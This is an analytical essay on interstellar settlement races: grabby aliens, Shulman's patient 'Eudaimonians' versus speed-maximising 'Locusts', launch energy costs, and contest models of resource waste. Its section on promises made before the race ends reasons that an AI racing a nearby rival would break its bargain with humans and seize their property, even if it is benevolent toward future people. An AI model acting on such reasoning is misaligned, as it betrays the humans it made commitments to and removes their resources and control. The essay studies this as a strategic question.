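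Aliens therefore make the share of our galaxies lost to each year of delay about 4 to 40 times as large, but they make the number lost smaller. We would lose about one galaxy every 40 to 1,300 years, compared with about three a year in an empty universe, because the aliens would have taken most of the distant galaxies whether we hurried or not. For the same reason, the yearly losses from cosmic expansion and from aliens can't be added together. A galaxy that drifts beyond our horizon isn't a loss to us if someone else was going to reach it first.

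Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year without space settlement forgoes a huge number of worthwhile lives. But he concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should try to make eventual settlement more likely rather than faster. Alien rivals shorten the delay that a given gain in safety can justify, but they do not reverse this conclusion. If the meeting with them is 200 million years away, a 1% proportional improvement in the chance of success still justifies a delay of more than a million years.

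Better engineering can also make up for a delay. In the 200-million-year case, a year of work that made the whole expansion faster by more than one part in 200 million would leave us with more territory than an immediate launch. A mature superintelligence might have nothing left to improve and so gain nothing by waiting, but it would still lose very little. Sandberg's *Space races* considers how hard a civilization should push for speed when it has alien rivals.

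### Objections to the model

Kipping (2026) says in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps argument, and that this reduces the impact of the grabby model. If the main advances in evolution happened readily once conditions on Earth allowed them, the true power would be lower and our early date less surprising. Hanson and colleagues accept that long unavoidable delays would lower the power. In their simulations, a lower power gives each civilization more galaxies and a longer wait before it meets a neighbor, so if this objection is right, a superintelligence would lose less by delaying.

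Our early date also has a rival explanation. Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, and *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that they are unlikely to host observers like us. If so, observers like us have much less of the future to appear in, and our date looks less early. The paper also tests a simple deadline as a stand-in for grabby aliens and finds that it does poorly, because a deadline cannot explain why we orbit a star like the Sun.

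Hanson and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this idea. They argued that red dwarfs would have to be almost entirely lifeless to remove the puzzle, which is hard to believe if life can take many different paths, for example on ocean worlds. With a power of 6, humans would still be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stayed habitable beyond 10 billion years. But being in the first 11% is not very surprising, so it would be weak evidence for an alien deadline. Both explanations could also be true, since lifeless red dwarfs would not stop anyone from expanding.

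Kipping's own model does not assume hard steps. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the speed of those machines and the earliest date at which they can appear. If launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the machines spread at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion would have been enough. Rapid filling therefore does not seem to depend on hard steps, the most disputed part of the grabby model.

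Whether we should believe that anyone has launched depends on how we reason from our own existence. One approach treats us as a random sample of the observers who actually exist. Kipping notes that we can then infer little about how full the universe is from finding ourselves in an empty region, since observers like us can only arise in such regions. Another approach gives more weight to possible universes with more observers, which favors a universe that is about 63% full under some simple assumptions.

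We can use Kipping's formula for a universe without cosmic expansion to estimate roughly how much territory we would lose by delaying, though the paper does not make this calculation. If the universe is 63% full, a galaxy that is still empty has an even chance of staying empty for another 1.3 billion years. If we set out now at the same speed as the machines, we would meet them in half that time, so a year's delay would lose us about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of our eventual territory. Even if the universe were 99.9% full, we would lose only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

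Other critics doubt that expansion would be visible. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects advanced civilizations to spread through small, inconspicuous machines that observe, compute and preserve information, without harvesting the energy of whole galaxies. If so, an empty sky would be weak evidence about how fast civilizations expand. Visible expansion is at least easier to test for. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds it in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, but notes that astronomers could look for it in distant galaxies.

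Hanson and colleagues reply that their model still works if the changes are subtle, as long as we would notice being inside alien territory, but that seeing no aliens would no longer imply a minimum expansion speed. This doesn't affect how much we would lose by delaying, because in their model halving everyone's speed also halves the average distance between civilizations, so the time until they meet stays the same.

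A larger change would require rivals who are very close. For a year's delay to cause a 1% loss, the meeting would have to be only 150 years away. Even if both sides moved at nearly the speed of light, the alien front would have to be within about 300 light-years of Earth today. If Kipping's static universe is 63% full, the chance that a front will reach us within 300 years is about one in eight million.

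We could have missed such neighbors. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, argue that the apparent lack of alien probes doesn't show a lack of aliens, because nobody has searched thoroughly. But a civilization that began in our galaxy would probably fill it quickly. Ivliev estimates that even probes traveling at 1% of light speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that expansion were partway through now, with nearby stars still unclaimed. If undetected machines already hold those stars, leaving a year earlier would not secure them.

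## The case that patient settlers can keep up

Rivals in distant galaxies give a settler little reason to hurry, but nearby rivals could matter more. In Hanson's frontier race, the faster lineage takes the front, however small its lead. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who want something from the stars besides speed would still lose almost nothing.

Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The "Eudaimonians", named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can also travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start turning resources into good lives.

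*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) calls this argument "far from unassailable", but accepts its main lesson that settling space serves many different goals. An agent can therefore be good at expanding without valuing expansion for its own sake.

### How little a goal weighs

Any probe that can reach an unfamiliar star and build more probes there needs an AI to run it, detailed star maps and a huge library of technical information. Shulman guessed that this might come to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to eventually produce good lives might add a billionth to that. An instruction just to obey orders that arrive later could be shorter still.

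Data would also be a small part of the probe's mass, next to its engines, shielding and factory equipment, so Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might slow travel by a trillionth. After the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light crosses in under four days. He expected chance to matter far more, since stars are unevenly spaced and meteorites or supernovas will delay some probes.

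In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually let the faster side get around the slower one and enclose it. But the reachable universe is finite. If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and their speeds differ by a trillionth, the faster one closes that gap only after travelling 10 trillion light-years, about 600 times the distance to the event horizon.

Shulman did not work out how large the penalty could be before his argument fails. A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose that space does not expand, that every craft flies at exactly its side's average speed, and that each place goes to whoever arrives first. If the two sides start 10 light-years apart and compete for everything within 10 billion light-years, the slower side gets these shares:

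| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.01 light-years | just under 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 light-years | about 0.01% |

So the argument has less room for error than it seems to. If Shulman's guess is too low by a factor of a thousand, the Eudaimonians lose most of their share, and if it is too low by a factor of ten thousand, they lose almost all of it.

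Chance would soften this, because if random delays of centuries are common, a lag of 10 light-years will seldom decide who gets a galaxy. But if each side sends many craft to every target, only its earliest arrival at each one counts, and the timing of those arrivals will vary much less. Starting farther apart also helps. Two sides that began 50,000 light-years apart, on opposite sides of a galaxy, could bear penalties 5,000 times larger for the same result. Against an alien civilization coming from the opposite direction, a settler who is 1% slower loses only about 1.5% of its volume. Tiny differences in speed are dangerous mainly between rivals who start close together and race in the same direction.

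### Whether the goal would survive the trip

A Eudaimonian lineage could also fail by turning into Locusts on the way. Living things change as they reproduce because copying introduces errors, and selection keeps the errors that help. Shulman pointed out that digital systems can compare spare copies and correct errors, which makes lasting changes many orders of magnitude rarer.

Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100,000 trillion. If the instructions take up only a billionth of the probe's storage, extra copies use almost none of it.

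One commenter on Shulman's argument replied that it works only if no mutants at the front do noticeably better without the goal. Error correction deals with accidental mutants, but a goal can also change without any copying error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). An agent that pursues power for the sake of something else may come to want power for its own sake, and that change would help it compete. Agents that don't mind if their values drift also save the resources that others use to prevent it. Even if the instructions are copied perfectly, a mind a billion years from now might interpret them differently than its makers did.

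Protecting goals from change also helps both sides. Error correction would stop new Locusts from appearing by accident, but it would keep any that set out at the start from becoming more patient.

The same commenter asked why anyone would build a Eudaimonian probe, since its makers would get nothing from happy lives in distant galaxies. Shulman answered that the first launches would take a huge mobilization of resources, and that plain replicators are not an exciting cause. Probes with a purpose could offer defense, scientific information and, from nearby stars, material sent home.

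### When there is nothing left to race for

Shulman accepted that Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed at first, because this would leave more for good lives overall. A settler who values all star systems equally should burn one whenever doing so gains more than one other system. Early in the race, a single system might have millions of descendant colonies, so even a slight gain in speed could justify burning a system.

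Settlers have less reason to burn resources as unclaimed space runs out, and none at the last systems within reach, because there is nowhere further to go. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so settlers would reach much of their territory when they had little left to gain by burning it. Locusts who had fallen behind might keep burning anyway. In Shulman's examples, they dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up with the front, or clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the front advice that briefly makes it a trillionth faster.

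Hanson largely agreed in the comments. Settlers who control a large part of the frontier at the beginning can control a large part of whatever is left unburned at the end. But they have to compete as hard as everyone else first, and leave each oasis unused until it is too far behind the front to help. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another comment noted that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

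Hanson's 2008 chapter had already described a less demanding version. A few of the colonists who have fallen far behind can give up the chase, develop their oasis and resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson argued that a lineage can do this now and then and remain competitive for a long time, because selection works against it "only weakly".

These choices could decide who holds most of a region. In Hanson's account, a group's share depends on how much of the passing frontier it made up and how often it left colonists behind. Suppose Eudaimonians make up 10% of the frontier and leave colonists at every oasis, while Locusts make up the other 90% and leave them at only one in a hundred. The Eudaimonians would then hold about 92% of the region.

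Patient settlers should still be careful about when they start leaving colonists behind. In the earlier illustration, where a colony launches about 403 seeds, holding back enough resources for one seed would slow its lineage by less than 0.01%. The lineage would fall about 3 light-years behind over 100,000 years, which hardly matters, but more than 700,000 light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion light-years. Settlers in a long race should therefore leave colonists only at oases that can no longer help the front.

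### Holding on to what they reach

None of this works if Locusts can take developed systems by force. The commenter who worried about mutants also argued that if defense takes a lot of resources, settlers will have to put everything they have into attack and defense to survive. Shulman replied that the distances between stars favor defenders. He conceded that a need for defense might ruin very slow plans, such as saving a star system's energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. In that case, the settlers could at least use their resources quickly.

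Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defenders have the advantage in space, but he is less sure. One commenter on his talk put the probability of a defensive advantage at about 80%, because whoever arrives first can hold a system with a small part of its resources unless an attacker uses far more. The commenter's reason for doubt was that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge incoming weapons. It also matters whether Locusts could gain by destroying what they can't capture, for example by making stars explode.

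Carlsmith mainly challenges Shulman's assumption that good agents can copy any strategy their rivals use. Locusts may gain a little speed by burning a galaxy that everyone else would rather keep. The Eudaimonians can copy them and lose the galaxy, or refuse and fall behind. Shulman answers that burning is worthwhile only while it gains more than it destroys, but this limits the loss without removing it. Some other handicaps are harder to remove. An agent with good values may refuse to lie or cheat, or may have to protect frail humans whom its rival can ignore.

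### Why markets reward patience

Economists have studied a different kind of competition, in which the patient tend to win. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that, when nobody can gain without someone else losing, whether investors keep their wealth in the long run depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple version for a world where the same gamble repeats every period. Each investor has a survival index:

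survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error.

The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, so a discount rate of 5% a year gives a factor of 1/1.05. Belief error measures how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero if they are correct. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

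Take two investors who start with equal consumption, have correct beliefs and get the same proportional benefit from a given percentage rise in consumption. If one discounts at 3% and the other at 5%, the patient one consumes about seven times as much after a century, and about 15,000 times as much after five centuries. Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose two investors bet once a year on a fair coin. One who discounts at 2% and wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time will outlast one who discounts at 5% and knows the coin is fair.

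The result needs complete markets, meaning that investors can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes how it can fail without them. Over-optimistic investors may push up asset prices until rational investors sensibly prefer to spend now, and so save too little to survive in the market. The proof also assumes that the economy's total resources are limited. It still works if they grow slowly but may fail if they grow too quickly, so it is not a reliable guide to a period when an AI's machines double every few months.

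A bigger difficulty for settlers is that the patient investor relies on ownership. She gets rich by buying assets from people who would rather spend, and nobody takes those assets while she waits. On Hanson's frontier, no one can buy an empty star system in advance, so a settler who waits may find it occupied.

In later posts, Hanson also predicts that competition will reward patience combined with the ability to plan. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that competition has slowly favored creatures and organizations that can plan further ahead. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organizations can make modest plans for a few years ahead. If competition lasts long enough, he expects that actors who care about the distant future and can plan for it will come to dominate. But first someone has to make long-term plans reliable, reward forecasters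 for being right about distant events, and find organizations that don't just follow the short-term views of the humans in charge. A superintelligence might meet these conditions much sooner than any human institution.

This is consistent with Hanson's earlier claim that the frontier rewards haste. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he argues that actors who take a long view must pay more attention to rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the next year, but is less likely to stay profitable for decades. An actor who cares only about tomorrow can ignore a small disadvantage that would ruin one who cares about the next million years.

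Markets and the space frontier reward much the same behavior. Successful investors spend little today and reinvest the rest, and successful colonists give up luxuries to build more seeds. But delay is worse for colonists, because they may lose a star to a rival rather than just some interest.

### Promises made before the race ends

Shulman's Eudaimonians have extremely patient values. They would accept billions of years without the lives they want in order to have more of them later. But until the race is over, an observer could hardly tell them from Locusts. So if keeping a promise to humans meant falling behind, even an AI with no time preference might treat that promise as a Locust would.

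The closer a rival is, the more territory a civilization loses by delaying. Suppose two civilizations 10 light-years apart both travel at nearly the speed of light, and one leaves a year late. In the direction pointing straight away from its rival, the late side has 10 fewer light-years to travel, but this advantage shrinks at wider angles. The late side loses every direction in which its advantage is less than one light-year. Its share of distant space falls from 50% to 45%, so it loses a tenth of its territory.

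Under these assumptions, the first year of delay has the same effect as a discount rate of 10%. The rate falls to 0.1% if the rival is 1,000 light-years away and to 0.002% at 50,000 light-years. If the gap is one light-year, a year's delay loses everything. Random differences in travel time would soften these figures, as well as the penalties for slower flight.

The bargain in the opening example supplies goods for the race and has a patience threshold of 5%. An AI would break such a bargain if its rival were 10 light-years away, but would keep it if the rival were 1,000 light-years away.

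An AI that cares about humans for their own sake wouldn't discount their welfare at 10%, but it might still break its promise. By leaving a year late, it loses 5% of reachable space, or about a billion galaxies. If it wants to fill them with happy people and could save that year by seizing human property, it has an enormous amount to gain, so its benevolence toward future people gives it a reason to betray the present ones. It might refuse anyway if it treats promises as binding whatever the consequences, which is one of the handicaps on Carlsmith's list.

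How much a promise to humans slows colonization also depends heavily on what it requires. Promising them a thousand galaxies when the race is over adds only a few lines of instructions, so by Shulman's reasoning it would slow colonization almost not at all. A promise to leave humans their factories and power stations during the race might delay it by years. Humans would need some of this second kind of promise too, because they have to survive the race to receive the galaxies.

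The pressure to break such a promise should be greatest before the first probes leave. Hanson's reply to Shulman depends on holding a large part of the frontier from the start, and resources at home can do most to secure it before launch. Later the frontier is too far away for anything on Earth to help much, so a Eudaimonian AI has less and less reason to take what the humans still have, although locusts might take it anyway for a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up.

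## How much of the commons a race would use up

How much of humans' property a racer would want depends partly on how much it must use up to win. Hanson left open how much it would need, and people who have studied the question since disagree.

### What it costs to launch at everything

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a single solar system could send craft directly to every galaxy within reach. Each craft carries a "replicator", which builds a colony when it arrives, as Hanson's seeds do. They put its mass at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Even lighter replicators exist in nature. An acorn can weigh one gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator, taken from a very cautious 1980 design.

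Magnetic launchers powered by sunlight would accelerate the craft, so it would need to carry fuel only for braking at its destination. Even so, nearly all of its mass would be for braking.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
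| Craft sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Launch time on the Sun's output | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of mirrors that would collect the Sun's output. The work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. The panels power machines that launch rock into space and turn it into more collectors, which beam energy back so that the machines can dig faster. Each batch takes five years to process, and the planet is gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

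The six hours in the title are for fusion craft, which need the most energy of the three. Six hours of sunlight is about one part in 20 quadrillion of the energy in the Sun's mass. Even the 500-tonne version would use about a millionth of the light the Sun emits in its lifetime.

These totals depend heavily on dust and engines, which Armstrong and Sandberg regard as the most vulnerable part of the design. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a craft, so they send 40 to each galaxy to make sure one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. If there were ten times as much of it, each galaxy would require about 700 trillion craft under their formula, and launching them all would take nearly five billion years of the Sun's output. Slower or better-shielded craft would avoid much of this increase.

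Engines matter almost as much. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 99% of light speed, a fusion craft would need a launch mass of 1.3 billion tonnes, and a fission craft would have to outweigh Jupiter. Sending 40 such fusion craft to every galaxy would take almost 60 million years of sunlight, which is less than 1% of the light the Sun emits in its lifetime. The extra speed might still be worth it for the farthest galaxies, because a craft at 99% of light speed crosses a billion light-years about 240 million years sooner than one at 80%. So a racer with mediocre engines could have reason to burn a great deal of energy.

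Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan undermines Hanson's prediction, which relies on many short hops. A craft that reaches a galaxy would build collectors there and send more craft to every star in it, so there might be only two steps between home and the last colony. The civilization at home could then decide in advance what the colonies would want. A direct flight also takes less time than zigzagging from star to star.

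That answers an argument about evolution well, but rivals who already want to win do not need to evolve. Two AIs that launch in the same week might each decide to use far more than six hours of the Sun's output. The plan has only one launcher, so it does not address what a second would change.

### The price of going faster

*Space races* takes up that question for settlers who can turn matter completely into energy. Suppose a settler has a mass *R* to spend, makes a fraction *f* of it into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy that a probe of mass *m* needs is (γ − 1)*mc*². Here γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which equals 1 at rest, 2 at 87% of light speed and 10 at 99.5%. The energy spent has to equal the energy available:

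(γ − 1) · *fRc*² = (1 − *f*) · *Rc*².

This simplifies to γ = 1/*f*, so the speed is *v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²). A settler who turns half of the mass into probes reaches 87% of light speed, and one who turns only a tenth reaches 99.5%.

| Share that becomes probes | γ | Speed | Arrives behind light after 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.436*c* | 1,294 years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.866*c* | 155 years |
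| 10% | 10 | 0.995*c* | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99995*c* | 18 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9999995*c* | 4 hours |

A racer who burns 90% of its budget instead of 50% gains 150 years over this distance. Burning 99% gains another five years, and burning 99.9% gains less than three more weeks. The faster the racer is already going, the more of the budget the same increase in speed uses and the less time it saves.

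The craft must also carry fuel to stop. With a perfect engine, its launch mass has to be 3.7 times the payload at γ = 2 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. When the launch energy is included, the lag behind light in years, at speeds close to that of light, is roughly the distance in light-years divided by the total mass used per unit of payload. Halving the lag therefore doubles the mass needed. At γ = 10, a settler uses about 200 kg for each kilogram delivered, so after 1,000 light-years the craft is about five years behind light.

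The doubling starts from a very small amount of matter. At γ = 10, sending a 30-gram replicator takes about 6 kg of matter. Sending one to each of the Milky Way's 100 billion or so stars would take about 600 million tonnes, the mass of an asteroid less than a kilometer across. A replicator sent to a star 50,000 light-years away would arrive about 250 years after light does. Cutting that delay to one year would take 250 times as much matter, which is still only the mass of an asteroid about five kilometers across.

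*Space races* gives a comparable figure for the whole reachable universe, which it assumes contains about 10²² stars. The mass of one solar system could send 5,400 tonnes of probes toward each of these stars at 96% of light speed. If every craft carries its fuel from home, the race can use up at most a tiny fraction of what it reaches.

Dust and radiation would probably limit a racer's speed long before fuel did. To get a rough upper limit on speed, Sandberg assumes that an impact destroys a probe if it carries enough energy to break all the probe's chemical bonds. On that assumption, a 5 kg probe made of something as strong as diamond can survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain only up to about γ = 2.5, and a 50 kg probe up to about γ = 16. Using more mass to build sturdier probes therefore lets a racer go faster, up to a point.

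Thin gas between the stars also heats a fast probe. At γ = 2, the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square meter, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about γ = 12, while a meter-long rod with a one-square-centimeter cross-section could reach γ = 96 before getting that hot. Engineers might find better shapes or shields, but more fuel would still stop helping at some speed.

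Racers at the speed limit can't make up for a late start by burning more fuel, so they care a great deal about each year of delay and have little use for more fuel. The race therefore affects a bargain with humans mainly by raising the racers' effective discount rate. It does little to raise what they would gain from expropriation, unless seizing human property lets them leave sooner.

### Why the richer side usually wins

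Below the speed limit, a small advantage in resources can decide who arrives first. Suppose two AIs each send the same number of identical craft to stars 1,000 light-years away, and the poorer one turns half of its mass into craft. If its rival has 1% more mass, the rival's craft arrive almost four years earlier, and with twice the mass they arrive 122 years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps each star, the AI with slightly more mass gets all of them.

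The poorer side could send fewer, faster craft to the stars it most wants. But if the richer side sees this, it can do the same and still win those stars, leaving some others for later. *Space races* concludes that the group with the most resources wins unless it is surprised, so secrecy helps the poorer side. When craft already travel at the speed limit, the richer side can no longer outpace the poorer one, and both may gamble on craft that will probably fail.

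Starting early can also be a mistake. A craft that leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂ still overtakes one that left at *v*₁ if the distance *L* is long enough:

*L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ > *d*.

If a thousand years of research raises a spacecraft's speed from 95% to 99% of light speed, a craft launched after the research will overtake one launched before it about 23,500 light-years out. On a journey of a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies waiting a year. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving. But the richer side then wins, so the poorer one has reason to launch early and secretly.

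A settler can also gather nearby resources before setting out for a distant destination. In Sandberg's example, the first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The second group has only enough resources to reach 55% of light speed, so a direct flight would take 361 years. If it first settles the stars around home and pools their resources, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it must gather for more than seven years but no more than forty, because after that the first group's head start is too large.

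The example favors the second group because it assumes that resources are ready to use as soon as someone arrives. Sandberg notes that putting them to use could take about 40 years, which is longer than the second group's 26-year lead. That delay matters little in longer races. The first group also makes what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake by not using its greater wealth to reach the nearby stars first.

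Stopping for fuel can also help settlers with no rivals. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies around it. A craft launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops to refuel every billion years, so settlers can reach more than six times the volume of space. This takes few resources, since only one craft and enough spares to replace losses have to refuel.

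If the competitors are aliens, *Space races* recommends concentrating craft at distances comparable to the typical gap between civilizations, rather than sending most of them as far as possible. If that gap is unknown, it recommends spreading them over many distances. Nearby space contains few stars, and aliens will probably have claimed the most distant ones before anyone from here arrives.

### When burning more makes sense

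Sandberg finds only two situations in which it is rational to burn very large amounts of resources. A settler might need to send an enormous number of craft to get even one through a dangerous region, or rivals travelling at the speed limit might launch extra craft as "lottery tickets", each with some chance of arriving first. Otherwise, he expects settlers to use very little energy on speed compared with the resources they can reach.

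He does not conclude that settlement is harmless, because settlers could still waste far more by using resources too early than by burning them to travel faster. The very slow plans that Shulman mentioned save energy until the universe is colder, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls in proportion to the temperature. *Space races* puts the loss from using energy too early at up to a factor of 10³⁰.

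A racer that burns one part in a trillion of its resources today loses one part in a trillion of its later computing, however much more efficient that computing is. The factor of 10³⁰ matters if the race leads settlers to use everything early, perhaps because they fear that someone else will take it. Sandberg assumes that nobody will try to take another settler's resources, because a settler who can turn matter into energy could destroy its holdings rather than let an invader have them. If that assumption fails, settlers might waste far more out of fear of invasion than they would to gain speed.

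(Some energy is worth using early in any case. Starlight that no one catches streams away into space, so saving it for later requires someone to collect it now.)

### Craft that burn what they pass

The craft considered so far burn fuel from home or from places where they stop. A craft that gathered matter in flight could burn the commons along its whole route. It could also use this matter to copy itself and spread out on the way to a galaxy, instead of landing at one star and settling the rest of the galaxy from there.

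Suppose an idle probe leaves for a galaxy 100,000 light-years across at 99% of light speed, and a multiplying fleet follows 10,000 years later at the same speed. When the fleet arrives, the probe's descendants have had 10,000 years to spread, so they hold at most the stars within 10,000 light-years of where the probe landed. The fleet reaches the rest of the galaxy almost at once and takes most of it. A society aboard the fleet might also discover better engines on the way.

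A race between such fleets could be very wasteful. Matter between the stars is almost at rest compared with the fleet, so the fleet has to accelerate any matter it keeps. At γ = 10, even a perfect engine uses up 20 kg of this matter for every kilogram the fleet keeps, and this ratio rises with the fleet's speed. The rest flies backward as radiation, which later settlers would find hard to use.

But there may not be enough gas between galaxies to gather. Space there contains at most about one proton per cubic meter, so a craft with a cross-section of one square centimeter would meet less than two milligrams of gas in a billion light-years. A scoop one kilometer wide would collect at most about 12 tonnes over the same distance, and it would hit far more dust. Detours to pass near stars would also delay a craft. If they lengthen its route by about 0.9%, a craft traveling at 99.9% of light speed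 arrives no sooner than one that flies straight at 99%.

A fleet could instead stop occasionally at a rich source of fuel and might still average more than 90% of light speed. The fastest fleets would then be the ones that needed the fewest stops. Refueling this way seems more plausible than collecting gas, but it would again produce something like Hanson's frontier, with repeated stops and decisions about what to burn. Such a frontier would be wasteful only if a fleet could use up much of a star system during a short stay.

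### Why cheap probes might not prevent waste

In the forum thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai proposed a simple model of a race that wastes a large part of what the racers own. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2 by burning some of what they own. Player A burns an amount *cA*, and player B burns *cB*. (These amounts have nothing to do with the speed of light.) Player A ends up with

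*U* = (0.5 − *cA*) + *cA*/(*cA* + *cB*).

The part in parentheses is what A has left of Galaxy 1, and the fraction is A's share of Galaxy 2. This is a proportional contest, in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort.

If A burns slightly more, it loses exactly that much of Galaxy 1. In return, its share of Galaxy 2 grows at the rate *cB*/(*cA* + *cB*)². A should keep burning until this rate falls to 1. B is in the same position, so both burn the same amount *c*, and the condition becomes

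*c*/(2*c*)² = 1/(4*c*) = 1.

The solution is *c* = 0.25, half of what each player started with. They split Galaxy 2 evenly and end with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have ended with a whole galaxy's worth.

An agreement would have given them the same even split, so neither side gained anything by burning resources. Wei Dai used this point to argue against an idea that Jessica Taylor had defended and that *The strategy-stealing assumption* develops. The idea is that if humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, humans might hope to keep 99% of the future by copying whatever works for the AI. In a race like this one, a side can copy its rival perfectly and keep its percentage share, but the total still shrinks by a quarter.

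Real races might well work like a proportional contest. Suppose both sides send identical craft to a star at the same time, random delays affect each craft independently, and the first to arrive takes the star. Every craft has the same chance of being first, so a side that sends 60% of the craft has a 60% chance of winning. Each craft is one of Sandberg's lottery tickets. If a craft took half the resources, both sides would send twice as many and burn the same total.

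The amount each player uses up depends heavily on the size of the prize, *P* galaxies, and on *q*, which measures how strongly extra effort affects the result. If A's share is *cA^q*/(*cA^q* + *cB^q*), the same reasoning gives *c* = *qP*/4 for each player, as long as both own that much and *q* is not above 2.

| Prize (*P*) | Decisiveness (*q*) | Each player burns | Share of what it owned |
|---|---|---|---|
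| 1 galaxy | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 galaxies | 1 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 2 galaxies | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 galaxy | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 1 galaxy | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |

With *q* = 0.1, a side that doubles its effort improves its odds by only 7%, so there is little point in trying harder. Effort could come to matter this little if both sides sent millions of craft to every star. Their earliest craft would arrive almost together, and a side that landed a minute late might still get part of the star.

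A race with more competitors uses up more of the commons. If ten players each own a tenth of Galaxy 1 and race for Galaxy 2 in a proportional contest, each burns 90% of what it owns.

Wei Dai also suggested that value might grow faster than resources do, since more mass in one place makes a larger black hole, which could absorb waste heat more efficiently. Suppose a share of Galaxy 2 is worth the square of its size, so that half the galaxy is worth a quarter of the whole. In the two-player race, each side would still burn 0.25 but would end with only 0.5, no better off than if Galaxy 2 had never existed. War could also destroy resources that neither side had burned as fuel.

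### Whether a star can burn fast enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought in the same thread that a race without negotiation would burn only a small fraction of resources. He argued that a settler could send an enormous number of probes at almost the highest possible speed using very few resources, so burning more aggressively would not help. He was not confident and said he had not looked into it seriously.

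Traveling near light speed takes few resources, so rivals gain little by using more to go faster. But as the lottery shows, they might still use a large amount to send more ships. Wei Dai similarly granted that getting ever closer to light speed stops being useful, but argued that a racer could gain by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them.

Another participant objected that turning matter into energy takes time, and that the frontier may have moved far away by the time the energy is available. This could also limit the lottery. If random delays vary by about a century, a craft launched a thousand years after the others has almost no chance of arriving first. A racer would then have reason to burn only the fuel it could use in the first few centuries, however much it owned.

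Stars naturally burn far too slowly to be used up in that time. In 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, the Sun emits about one part in 100,000 of its lifetime light and less than one part in 100 million of its mass-energy. Settlers would need a much faster method to burn half of a galaxy during a race. Wei Dai suggested feeding matter to small black holes, which give off energy as radiation. Nobody knows whether this would be practical on the scale of a star.

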